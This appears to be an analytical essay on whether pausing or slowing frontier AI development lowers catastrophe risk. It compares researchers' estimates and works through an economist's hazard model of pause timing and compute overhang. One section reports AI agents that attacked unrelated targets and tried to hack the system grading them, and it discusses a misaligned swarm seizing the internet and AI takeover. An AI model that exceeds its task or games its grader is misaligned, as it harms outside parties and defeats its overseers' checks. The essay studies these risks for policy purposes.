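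Delays of the same length may also differ in value depending on when they happen. A fixed limit on computing power causes most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer the delay to come late in the takeoff, when haste is more dangerous and AI can contribute more to safety research. Its members agree on slowing AI development sharply once AI fully automates software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about doing so today, with some expecting clear benefits and others expecting a neutral or slightly positive effect.

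### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if developers spent it on alignment. He does not attach a probability to this claim.

Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He was also alarmed when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task, and individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group. They also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a year's delay could determine whether developers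 learn to prevent such behavior before it becomes disastrous.

Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company and check its safety practices, a step Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Companies in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In November, he added an outline for US legislation, including the 60-to-90-day wait in the table, and wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

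Lifland reads Amodei as suggesting that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though Amodei does not say so outright. Lifland believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China allows. He does not expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align a superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI helping with the research.

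Some of this disagreement may come from different starting points. If "very small" means 1 percent, someone who starts from a 75 percent risk needs to halve the cumulative hazard about seven times, while someone who starts from 10 percent needs between three and four halvings. In the AI Futures Project's example, regulation lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which is fewer than one and a half halvings. Amodei gives neither a starting risk nor a rate of progress, so his readers cannot check whether a year or two would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains more generally that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

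### Barnett and Greenblatt on a two-year pause

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave a more explicit estimate in an online exchange about "Winning the power to lose", an essay Katja Grace published in *world spirit sock stack* in November 2024. He put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction in the next 30 years at 4 percent. He was very skeptical that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. In his view, safety researchers learn mainly from developing AI and seeing how people use it, and a pause would interrupt both. He also feared that the institutions needed to enforce a pause would make the world less free.

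Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied with an estimate for a different policy. He proposed a two-year pause that would begin when AI could do all the work relevant to safety. It would happen only if AI would otherwise go from automating AI research to being vastly more capable than people in less than about a year, and if researchers had not already solved alignment convincingly. During the pause, companies could keep deploying existing systems and finding new uses for them, and might train cheaper or faster ones, but general capability would stop rising.

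Greenblatt judged that this pause would cut the risk of AI takeover, in which an AI seizes a large fraction of power against its developers' intentions, by about half, or perhaps a third. Without a pause, he expected developers to have only a few months with AI of this level before they had to hand safety work over to it, and to spend perhaps 7 percent of their effort on alignment in that time (his range was 3 to 20 percent). A two-year pause with 70 percent of effort on alignment would provide about ten times as much time and ten times as much effort per month, or roughly 100 times as much safety work.

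Greenblatt is guessing that 100 times the work would halve the risk. He says only that most assumptions about the returns to effort would imply a decent reduction. The guess is not especially optimistic, though, because lowering a 30 percent risk to 15 percent with 100 times the work requires each doubling of the work to reduce the cumulative hazard by about 11 percent. Each doubling would have to achieve more if research from before the pause remains useful, because the pause would then multiply the total relevant work by much less than 100. Greenblatt accepts that substantial work would precede the pause but suspects that much of it would not carry over to the new systems.

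He then compares the gain with the cost to people now alive:

- He gives transformative AI an 85 percent chance of arriving within the 30 years, takeover a 30 percent chance if it does, and extinction a 25 percent chance after a takeover. Multiplied together, these come to about 6 percent, close to Barnett's 4 percent.
- He guesses that a takeover would kill half of humanity on average and might leave some survivors much worse off. For people alive today, he treats it as roughly as bad as the death of three-fifths of them.
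- A 30 percent chance of takeover is then as bad as losing 18 percent of humanity (0.30 × 0.6).
- If a year's delay is as bad as the death of 0.5 percent of humanity, it is worthwhile when it removes 0.5/18, or about one thirty-sixth, of the takeover risk. Greenblatt rounds this to one-fortieth.

By the same arithmetic, a two-year pause loses the equivalent of 1 percent of humanity. Cutting takeover risk by a third saves the equivalent of 6 percent, and cutting it by half saves 9 percent. The benefit would therefore exceed the loss even if Greenblatt had overestimated the pause's effect fivefold.

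Barnett estimates a lower risk, so a delay has to remove a larger share of it to be worthwhile. If only his 4 percent chance of extinction counts, a year's delay that does the same harm has to remove one-eighth of that risk. A two-year pause that halved the risk would still do twice as much good as harm. The two men disagree more about whether a pause would produce useful safety research than about how likely extinction is. They also disagree about how a slowdown would affect freedom. Greenblatt thinks a very fast takeoff would concentrate power because most people would have no time to respond, so he thinks a well-timed slowdown would probably spread power more widely. Neither his calculation nor Barnett's 4 percent includes this effect.

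### A quick model of racing

Another forum discussion concerned a small model of whether AI developers should race. Its author spent less than an hour writing it in Squiggle, a programming language for calculations with uncertain quantities. A critic objected that readers could learn little from it beyond whether alignment is hard, and that racing is a different decision from pausing alone. The author answered that racing and pausing are opposite ends of one scale, so a push toward one has roughly the opposite effect of a push toward the other. This holds only loosely, because a leading developer may keep its lead if it slows a little but gives it up if it stops.

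The author also challenged those who want the safest company to stay in front to give their own estimates. As an illustration, the author offered a 30 percent chance that researchers use AI to solve alignment, a 3 percentage point increase in the chance of a global pause if there is a unilateral pause, and a 50 percent chance that the second-place company would make a satisfactory attempt at alignment.

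These inputs are enough for a rough comparison. Suppose that a global pause always ends well, that a leader which stops never regains its place, and that AI is otherwise safe only if the company in front makes a satisfactory attempt and it works. If the leader continues, the chance of a good outcome is 30 percent. If it pauses, the chance is

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.18.

Continuing is clearly better than pausing on these numbers. To be as good as continuing, the pause would have to raise the chance of a global pause by about 18 percentage points instead of 3. If the second company were 90 percent likely to make a satisfactory attempt, about 4 points would be enough.

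In this calculation, the difficulty of alignment can by itself change whether pausing or continuing is better, though the critic wanted more detail than whether alignment is hard. If using AI to solve alignment has a 5 percent chance of working, pausing gives a 5.4 percent chance of a good outcome and continuing gives 5 percent. The two choices are equal when the chance of it working is about 6 percent.

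### Whether safety research continues during a pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose raised a similar doubt earlier than Barnett, in 2023. She opposed a pause partly because she thought alignment research needs feedback from advancing models. If capabilities stopped advancing, she said, researchers would exhaust what they could learn from existing systems and would have to theorize about later ones. She also argued that enforcing a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny, an objection that applies even if research goes well.

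Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The Hugging Face incident supports his view of current models, since it gives researchers real examples of agents colluding and attacking their grader that they can study without training a stronger model. It is weaker evidence about how long researchers would keep making useful discoveries if capabilities did not advance for two years.

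Greenblatt replies to Barnett that rapid progress also deprives people of feedback. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it within months, people have almost no time to see how the new systems behave before depending on them. A pause at the right moment would let people hand some safety work to AI, check the results and correct mistakes. Under Greenblatt's version of a pause, people would also keep using AI in the real world, which Barnett considers essential. But they would get no evidence from more capable systems, and if the most serious failures appear only in those, a pause of any length would leave them undiscovered.

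Waiting to pause until AI can do most of the safety work is risky, because developers first have to build systems that may already be hard to control. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* accepts some of this danger when the leader has limited time to spend, because a later pause leaves more time to make the handover to AI safe. It leaves open an earlier pause if developers have a large lead or their methods for controlling AI stop working. Westover's cliff is a reason to pause sooner even if neither condition holds, since developers may misjudge how close they are to dangerous capability.

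The value of a late pause therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up safety research. Amodei's evidence from 2026 is about building stronger models, and safety research may not speed up as much. Developers can often test for a gain in capability, but Greenblatt warns that AI may have to take on open-ended safety tasks whose results people cannot check directly. Attendees at one summit on AI risk were divided over whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or only a hope, but they broadly agreed that talent was the main constraint on AI safety. If so, more computing power would help researchers less than more time would, unless AI can substitute for the missing people.

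The rules of a pause also affect the research done during it. The AI Futures Project's publication requirement might lead companies to keep their best code and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less applicable to their strongest models. A nine-month limit on models used for AI research would slow safety researchers too if it applied to them. The project would prefer to exempt safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemption if companies exploited it.

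*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes three abilities that rules on AI development can strengthen or weaken separately. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, risk evaluation is the ability to measure and forecast danger, and capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when necessary. A pause directly provides restraint. Barnett expects it to do little for safety progress, while Greenblatt's estimate that a pause would halve the risk assumes that developers turn most of their effort to alignment once the pause begins.

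## Gan's model of one developer and the value of a month

The AI Futures Project's fall from 75 to 40 percent is one judgment about a whole policy. It does not show how much a single month of delay contributes, or whether a month early in the takeoff is worth as much as one near the end. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model that estimates both, using the project's judgments as inputs. The model covers one developer during the takeoff period and includes rivals only as a limit on how long that developer can wait. It defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

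### Compute, capability, knowledge and hazard

The developer's computing power, K, grows at a constant rate G:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(Gt).

Gan assumes that the developer's compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over an 18-month takeoff. At full speed, the developer uses half of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers.

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at its end. It rises at a speed of

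v = φ(F) × √(xK),

where x is the share of computing power in capability research. Because of the square root, four times as much computing power only doubles the speed. The factor φ(F) represents the help that AI gives with its own development, and it grows tenfold from start to finish. Together, the two effects make research about 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning. The developer needs 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and only three to cover the second.

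Safety knowledge, S, grows each month by

σ × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)],

where s is the share of computing power in safety research and σ is the safety yield at the usual share of 5 percent. The first 0.5 is learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as what developers find out by studying models already in use. The rest has diminishing returns. A developer that put everything into safety, 20 times the usual share, would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

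Capability, speed and knowledge then enter the same hazard equation as before:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S).

Gan chooses the state hazard h and the step hazard k so that they contribute equally at full speed and three-quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range. The hazard rate climbs from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. A month at that final rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan counts no danger after the takeoff, assuming that an AI still under control at that point could help align its successors.

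### Judgments, assumptions and fitted numbers

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Probability under regulation | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment, which Gan treats as the result of a 12-month pause |
| Longest acceptable delay | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
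| Growth of computing power, and how it is divided | Doubles every six months; 50, 5 and 45% | Gan's assumption |
| Effect of computing power and better AI on research speed | Square root; tenfold | Gan's assumption |
| Learning without dedicated computing power | Half of the usual amount | Gan's assumption |
| State hazard's share of the danger, and the share in the upper half of capability | 50%; 75% | Gan's assumption |
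| Overall research speed and overall level of hazard | Set to match 18 months and 75% | Gan's fit |
| Safety yield (σ) | 0.086 a month | Gan's fit to the 40% |

Nobody has measured the safety yield in units of hazard. Gan infers it by assuming that the project's regulation works exactly like a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual share and computing power does not grow. For such a pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, σ must be 0.086, which means that a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Because Gan chose σ to produce this effect, the model can't test whether a year's pause would have it.

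Treating the regulation as a pause probably overstates the effect of time alone. The AI Futures Project expected its cap on risk to slow companies down and also give them reason to choose safer but more expensive designs, spend more on monitoring and withdraw a model they caught misbehaving. If half of the fall in cumulative hazard came from measures like these, the same fitting procedure would give a yield of about 0.034, well under half of Gan's figure.

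A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), varies the judgment of how much risk would remain after the pause. The yield is 0.117 if the remaining risk would be 30 percent and 0.060 if it would be 50 percent. A direct measurement of the yield would have to show how much a particular piece of safety work lowers assessed hazard. Counts of papers and scores on safety tests do not measure this.

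Some of the assumed inputs can be compared with company data. Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026, which matches a doubling every six months. Gan calls this a fast case because Anthropic was growing unusually quickly and spending is not the same as physical capacity. Anthropic also estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of 2026. Gan's division implies about 9 percent (5 of the 55 points that go to research), so the scenario may start with a larger share for safety than Anthropic's.

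### Deriving the value of a month

Suppose the developer stops capability research for a month and then continues exactly as it would have done, one month later. Three quantities determine whether the month reduces risk:

- A is the cumulative hazard still ahead when the pause begins.
- m is the safety knowledge that the month adds.
- w is the hazard of standing still, which is the state hazard of the current system after allowing for what researchers already know.

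The new knowledge multiplies all later hazard by e^(−m), which for a small m removes about mA. Keeping the current system in use for another month costs w. The value of a month, in cumulative hazard saved, is therefore

mA − w.

At the start of Gan's scenario, with safety research at its usual share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. A one-month pause at that point lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

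A twelve-month pause lowers risk by less than twelve times as much as a one-month pause, because each month of research removes 8.3 percent of a smaller remaining hazard. After a year, the later hazard is 0.356 times its original value, falling from 1.386 to 0.493. The hazard during the pause itself adds 0.018. The total of 0.511 corresponds to a probability of 40 percent, the value to which the model was fitted.

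The next table applies Gan's equations to later dates. Its last column shows how much of the later hazard a month of research would have to remove for the pause to break even.

| Month when the pause starts | Capability reached | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month | Break-even research result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.2% |
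| 6 | 0.10 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.4% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 1.4% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 4.8% |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 24% |

The value of a month's pause reaches zero at month 15.9. By then the remaining future hazard has fallen by only a third, but the hazard during a pause has risen 35-fold. A late pause fails mainly because the developer keeps a dangerous system while it waits, and only partly because less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

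That explanation depends on how much of the danger is state hazard, a share Gan sets at half without evidence. If none of it were state hazard, standing still would be safe, so no pause could add risk. The exact share matters less, because danger rises steeply near the end. With the yield held at 0.086, the value would turn negative shortly before month 15 if all the danger were state hazard, and at about month 16.6 if a quarter of it were.

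The overall level of risk does not affect when the value turns negative. If a full-speed takeoff carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75, A and w would shrink in the same proportion, so the change would still come at month 15.9. The first month of a pause would then lower the probability by 1.8 percentage points instead of 3.

A slowdown is worth less per month than an early pause because it spreads the extra time over the whole takeoff, including the levels where standing still is dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts the value per month at 0.083 for a small cut in the share of computing power that goes to capability research. Halving that share extends the takeoff only from 18 to about 22 months, because the developer reaches the later levels with more computing power.

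The value of a slowdown can also be negative throughout, as when there is no step hazard and the state hazard is the same at every level of capability. Whether development is fast or slow, researchers then learn the same amount in each calendar month and face the same danger, so slower development only adds another month of exposure at the end.

### Where the freed computing power goes

A pause frees the half of the developer's computing power that went to capability research. If all of it moves to safety, the safety share rises from 5 to 55 percent and researchers learn 2.16 times as fast. The value of a month at the start then rises from 0.117 to 0.255, and it stays positive until month 16.7. If the developer instead uses all its computing power to serve customers, including the 5 percent that safety research used, learning falls to half its usual speed. A month at the start is then worth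 0.057, and the value turns negative at month 14.8.

These differences become very large over a full year. For a 12-month pause at the start, the formula gives a 15 percent risk if the freed computing power goes to safety and about 57 percent if it all goes to customers. This assumes that development afterwards repeats its original path. In Gan's comparison of policies, the developer resumes with the extra chips it acquired during the pause, and the figures are 20 and 63 percent.

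The customer version lowers risk only because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no computing power of its own. Without that half, researchers would learn nothing from a year of serving customers, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to almost 76 percent when development repeated its path. The assumption resembles Matthew Barnett's view that people learn about safety by using AI in the real world, although Barnett thinks they also need to keep developing it.

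The safety version depends on very productive research. Gan's developer puts 55 percent of its computing power into safety and removes 17 percent of the remaining hazard each month. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that two years with 70 percent of effort on alignment would halve a 30 percent risk, which works out to a net reduction of about 3 percent a month. Greenblatt has a later pause in mind, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but Gan's assumption about concentrated safety research is far more optimistic.

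A developer can also add to safety research without pausing. Gan considers raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent by taking from the customers' share and leaving capability research unchanged. This lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent and delays no milestone. The result is about as good as that of a year's pause in which customers get everything. If the developer concentrates the extra safety work early in the takeoff, the risk falls to 51 percent. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger, and customers give up less because computing power is still scarce and the models are weaker.

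Under either version, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff. With the loss held at that level, also slowing capability research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point in the best policies Gan tested. If society is willing to let customers lose 69 percent of those services, adding a slowdown lowers the risk by a further 9 to 16 points, depending on whether they could use the computing power that capability research releases when the takeoff ends.

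### Early and late pauses

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late in the takeoff, but in Gan's baseline a 12-month pause works best when it begins at the very start. Gan therefore looks for conditions that would favor waiting.

One possibility is that stronger models make safety research more productive, as Amodei believes they already have since 2023. Gan represents this with a safety yield that triples between the start and the end of the takeoff. Another is that lessons from weak models stop applying to strong ones. In that case, knowledge fades as capability rises, and its monthly growth becomes

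σ(F) × y(s) − d × v × S,

where y(s) stands for the bracket in the earlier formula and d is the rate of fading. With d = ln 2, half of what researchers know at the start is useless by the end. Fading depends on the distance that capability has moved, so nothing fades while the developer pauses.

The table shows the best time to start a 12-month pause if the freed computing power goes to safety. In each row, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent if development continues at full speed.

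| Safety yield during the takeoff | Knowledge that survives to the end | Best start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Constant | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

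Rising research productivity does not by itself justify delaying the pause. In the baseline, a year of concentrated research at the start already removes almost nine-tenths of later hazard, so a more productive year could add little, and the period before the pause would be unprotected. Fading alone moves the best date for the pause by two months and gains only 0.03 points.

When both changes apply, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9.2. A month of research then yields 22 percent more knowledge than at the beginning, and about 14 percent more of that knowledge survives to any later model. Waiting until then improves the result by only 3 points. Fading affects the size of the benefit much more than its timing, since it reduces the effect of an immediate pause from 60 to about 44 points.

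Even month 9.2 is not late in the sense the AI Futures Project intends, because capability has covered only 18 percent of its range by then, although half of the 18 months have passed. A pause near the top of the range would need some further advantage. It could have one if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for and Gan's step hazard excludes. It could also have one if danger continues after the takeoff, because knowledge gained at the last moment would then still help protect against it.

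### When safety research produces nothing

If the safety yield is zero, S never grows. A constant limit on capability research then only adds state hazard, because the developer spends longer at every level of capability.

Gan tests a version of the AI Futures Project's minimum compute shares that leaves 7.7 percent of computing power for capability research and assigns 25 percent to safety. This lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30. With a zero yield, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, entirely because cumulative state hazard rises from 0.69 to about 0.93. The hazard grows by roughly a third while the takeoff grows by two-thirds, because most of the added months fall at the low, relatively safe levels.

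The project's other option, which allows companies to use only older models for AI research, raises the risk much more in this case. Gan sets the lag at 21 months so that it also delays development by a year. The rule raises the probability by 16.8 points, to about 92 percent, and state hazard reaches about 1.8. The project likes the rule partly because it slows development most when progress is fastest. In Gan's scenario, progress is fastest near the end, when each added month is most dangerous, so this feature makes the rule worse without useful safety research.

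A pause without learning also adds exposure if development then follows the same path it would have taken without the pause. But in Gan's simulations, early pauses lower the risk by 4 or 5 points because the developer resumes with more computing power and passes through the dangerous levels faster.

Some of these results also hold when the yield is small but positive rather than zero. At one-hundredth of the fitted yield, the compute minimums still raise the risk by 4.6 points. When safety research already has 15 percent of computing power, Gan estimates that a slight cut in capability research reduces hazard only if the yield is at least about 16 percent of its fitted value. At that threshold, a month of research at the usual 5 percent share removes about 1.4 percent of later hazard.

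### Results across ten versions of safety research

Gan repeats the comparison of policies for ten versions of how safety research works, including the baseline. The yield of safety research is positive in all of them. In five versions, the yield is a quarter, half or one and a half times the baseline, or it triples during the takeoff, or half of the knowledge fades. The other four cover safety research that improves with the absolute amount of computing power, safety work that advances capability as a side effect, and two cases in which danger continues after the takeoff. In each version, Gan adjusts every policy to delay development by a year, except the policy that takes computing power only from customers.

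The table reports changes in the probability of catastrophe in percentage points, starting from 75 percent. Negative numbers are reductions in risk.

| Policy | Baseline | Range across the ten versions | With a zero yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | −58.6 | −70.9 to −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Pause, freed computing power to safety | −54.8 | −67.8 to −20.8 | −4.9 |
| More safety research at customers' expense, no delay | −29.1 | −43.7 to −7.4 | 0 |
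| Pause, all computing power to customers | −12.3 | −16.7 to −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Cap on the monthly hazard rate | −10.5 | −73.7 to +24.5 | Development never finishes |
| Lag on models used for AI research | −6.8 | −36.0 to +12.1 | +16.8 |

The policies with the most consistent benefits move computing power into safety research early. In the baseline, adding safety research without delay does more than twice as much good as a one-year pause spent serving customers. The length of a delay therefore predicts its effect poorly, even within one model and one set of judgments.

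The lag and the cap add most of their time late, so their results depend heavily on the version of the model. The lag lowers the risk most, by 36 points, when safety research grows with the developer's total computing power. It lowers the risk by 30 points when the final system's state hazard continues after the takeoff. Both policies raise the risk when the yield is half the baseline or less, and raise it slightly when half of the knowledge fades.

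### A monthly cap with a deadline

A cap on hazard can backfire because it limits the danger in each month but not the number of months. Gan sets the baseline cap at 0.049 a month for all three companies together, which requires exactly one year of delay at the fitted yield. If the yield is only a quarter as large and the cap is unchanged, the developer needs 52 extra months to comply. The takeoff then lasts about 70 months, and a monthly hazard just under the cap can total 3.4, compared with 1.386 at full speed. In Gan's simulation, the probability of catastrophe reaches 95 percent.

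A government can meet both the cap and a one-year limit on delay only if safety research is reasonably productive. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it almost six times. At the fitted yield, a developer that used all its computing power for safety would need 2.9 months for each halving and at least 17.2 months in total. Only 30 months are available, so no policy can meet both limits if the yield is below 57 percent of its fitted value. If half of the regulation's effect came from measures other than time, the yield would be 0.034, which is too low.

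Gan also constructs a policy that succeeds when the yield is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. The developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety, then repeats the full-speed path with a smaller share of its enlarged stock of chips and uses the rest for safety. At that minimum yield, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk. Customers receive nothing until month 30 and so lose 13 percent of the value of their services over five years. Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work when the yield is between 57 and 69 percent of the fitted value.

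If the government could be sure of the fitted yield, the developer would need to devote only the first 7.5 months entirely to safety, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services. Evidence about the yield is valuable even if it does not change anyone's mind about the risk, because the yield determines how much delay and lost service a given level of protection requires.

### A slower takeoff

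In the AI Futures Project's model, the median forecasts for this stretch of development are nine to 18 months, but the 90th-percentile forecasts range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecaster. Gan repeats the analysis for a 36-month takeoff with the same 75 and 40 percent judgments.

The fitted yield is almost unchanged at 0.084, so a month at the start is still worth about 0.116. Under Gan's equations, the value of a month turns negative at about month 33.6, which is 2.4 months before the end, compared with 2.1 months in the shorter takeoff. A longer takeoff therefore adds many months in which a pause would help, but only slightly lengthens the period in which it would do harm.

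If half of the knowledge fades, the best start for a 12-month pause moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3. If the yield also triples, the best start moves from month 9.2 to month 26.1, and waiting until then improves the result by 6 points instead of 3. Capability is only about a quarter of the way up its range at month 26, because much of the rise comes at the end.

With a zero yield, the compute minimums raise the risk by 1.7 points in the three-year takeoff, compared with 5.4 in the shorter one, because an extra year lengthens it proportionally less. The lag on research models still raises the risk by 14.5 points. The cap's effect changes sign if the yield is half its fitted value and the cap stays fixed, raising the risk by 6.6 points in the shorter takeoff but lowering it by 0.3 points in the longer one.

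## Compute and methods that build up during a pause

In Gan's model, the chips a developer accumulates during an early pause lower risk even when safety research makes no progress. Many opponents of a pause expect the same buildup to make a catastrophe more likely.

### The argument from overhang

*Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI risk, describes an argument against a pause. AI improves because researchers find better methods and manufacturers make faster, cheaper chips. A six-month pause in training the largest models would slow work on methods slightly and not slow progress in chips at all. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use six months of improvements at once, so AI would advance in one large jump. Gradual progress seems safer because developers can find and fix faults in one system before they build a much stronger one.

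This argument covers both compute and algorithmic overhang, but how much of each builds up depends on what the pause stops. If a government limits only the largest training runs, companies can keep buying chips and testing new methods in smaller experiments. If it halts all capability research, work on methods mostly stops, but chips still accumulate unless the government also limits their production.

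A limit on the largest training runs leaves much AI research unaffected. The research group Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*).

Developers may also be unable to use everything that accumulates during a pause. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 article from AI Impacts, compares two extremes. In one, capability quickly returns to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays everything afterward by a year. The article concludes that the real outcome would fall somewhere between them. Developers learn from each large training run how to carry out the next, and better AI products bring in revenue, investment, staff and data. A pause interrupts these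 processes, which makes capability less likely to catch up fully.

### Waiting and catching up in Gan's model

Gan's developer recovers part of the lost time. Let t₀ be the month in which it would reach a given level of capability without a pause, and t₁ the month in which it reaches that level after pausing for δ months from month z. Then

e^(γt₁) = e^(γt₀) + C, where C = e^(γz) × (e^(γδ) − 1).

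Here γ is the rate at which growing computing power alone speeds up research, and in the scenario it is high enough to double research speed each year. C is the research the developer did not do during the pause and has to make up.

For a 12-month pause at the start, C is 2 − 1 = 1. Without the pause, the takeoff ends in month 18, when e^(γt₀) is 2.83. With the pause, the exponential has to reach 3.83, which happens in month 23.2, so a year's pause delays the end of the takeoff by only 5.2 months. Compared with the same stage of a takeoff without the pause, the developer moves twice as fast just after restarting and about 1.35 times as fast at the end.

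Gan finds that even if safety research produces nothing, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent. Waiting adds 12 months of state hazard from the initial system, or 12 × 0.00235 = 0.028. Faster progress afterward removes 0.201, because the developer spends less time at every later level. Total step hazard stays the same, so cumulative hazard falls by 0.173.

In this scenario, the overhang lowers risk because the developer spends an extra year with its weakest system and almost seven fewer months with stronger ones, which are far more dangerous. If state hazard were the same at every level, the pause would instead add about 0.20 to cumulative hazard, because the whole takeoff would last 5.2 months longer.

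A later pause holds the developer at a more dangerous level. Between the start and month 12.8, the hazard from a year of waiting rises from 0.03 to about 0.27, while the hazard avoided by catching up rises only from 0.20 to about 0.27. A pause that begins after month 12.8 therefore increases risk. In a 36-month takeoff, a pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2.3 points, and a pause can begin as late as month 30 and still help.

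### When haste adds danger

These results depend on Gan's assumption that step hazard per month is proportional to speed. Suppose instead that it is proportional to speed to the power p (Trammell and Aschenbrenner's ζ), with p = 1 in Gan's case. If p = 2, doubling speed doubles the total step hazard of covering a given stretch of capability. Safety research then has to halve the hazard to compensate, which requires ln 2, or about 0.69, of safety knowledge, or about eight months of research at Gan's fitted yield of 0.086 a month.

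If p = 2 and step hazard still makes up half of the danger at full speed, catching up after the 12-month pause adds about 0.29 of step hazard, more than the 0.173 that the pause saves in Gan's version. The probability of catastrophe then rises from 75 to about 78 percent instead of falling to 70. The pause starts to raise the probability once p passes a threshold between 1.6 and 1.7, and nobody has measured p.

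If safety research is productive, the overhang has another drawback. The table shows what Gan's equations, with the exponent added, give for a 12-month pause at the start. Safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of computing power, and the risk without a pause is 75 percent in every case.

| After the pause | Risk with no safety learning | Risk at the fitted safety yield |
|---|---|---|
| No extra chips, original speed | 76% | 40% |
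| Extra chips, p = 1 | 70% | 52% |
| Extra chips, p = 2 | 78% | 59% |

Gan fitted the yield to the 40 percent figure. At that yield, the extra chips raise the risk to 52 percent even when haste adds no danger of its own. By the time the developer reaches the final level, safety researchers have gained only 5.2 months from the pause instead of 12. The pause is still much safer than full speed, so a compute overhang can reduce the benefit of a productive pause without making the pause harmful.

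*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post, argues that opponents of a pause must show that progress afterward would be so fast that researchers would know less about alignment at a given level of capability than they would have without the pause. That cannot happen in Gan's baseline, where knowledge grows with time and the developer reaches every level later with a pause. It could happen if researchers learned mainly by studying the strongest systems. The developer takes 2.9 months to cover the upper half of the capability range without a pause and 2.1 months after the pause, so researchers would have over a quarter less time with the systems that taught them most.

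A government could prevent the catch-up by also restricting development after the pause. In Gan's scenario, a developer that restarts a year late can follow its original path by using one-eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half. AI Impacts similarly suggests that a limit on training should rise gradually or be replaced by safety tests, instead of expiring.

### How much would build up in a year

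According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Companies achieved this with more chips, better chips and longer training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, the world's stock of AI computing power would also grow about 2.5-fold during a one-year pause.

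Gan's fourfold growth therefore fits a rapidly expanding developer better than the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the total, but they cannot do so indefinitely, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. If 2.5-fold growth replaces fourfold growth in Gan's equations, a 12-month pause at the start without safety learning would lower risk by about 3.6 points instead of 4.7.

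Some informal estimates of the buildup are much too high. In the discussion of *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a reader supposed that a three-year pause would bring three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. The same money would then buy 64 times as much computing power. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, or about 3.3-fold over three years. A developer could still gain much more computing power than that by spending more.

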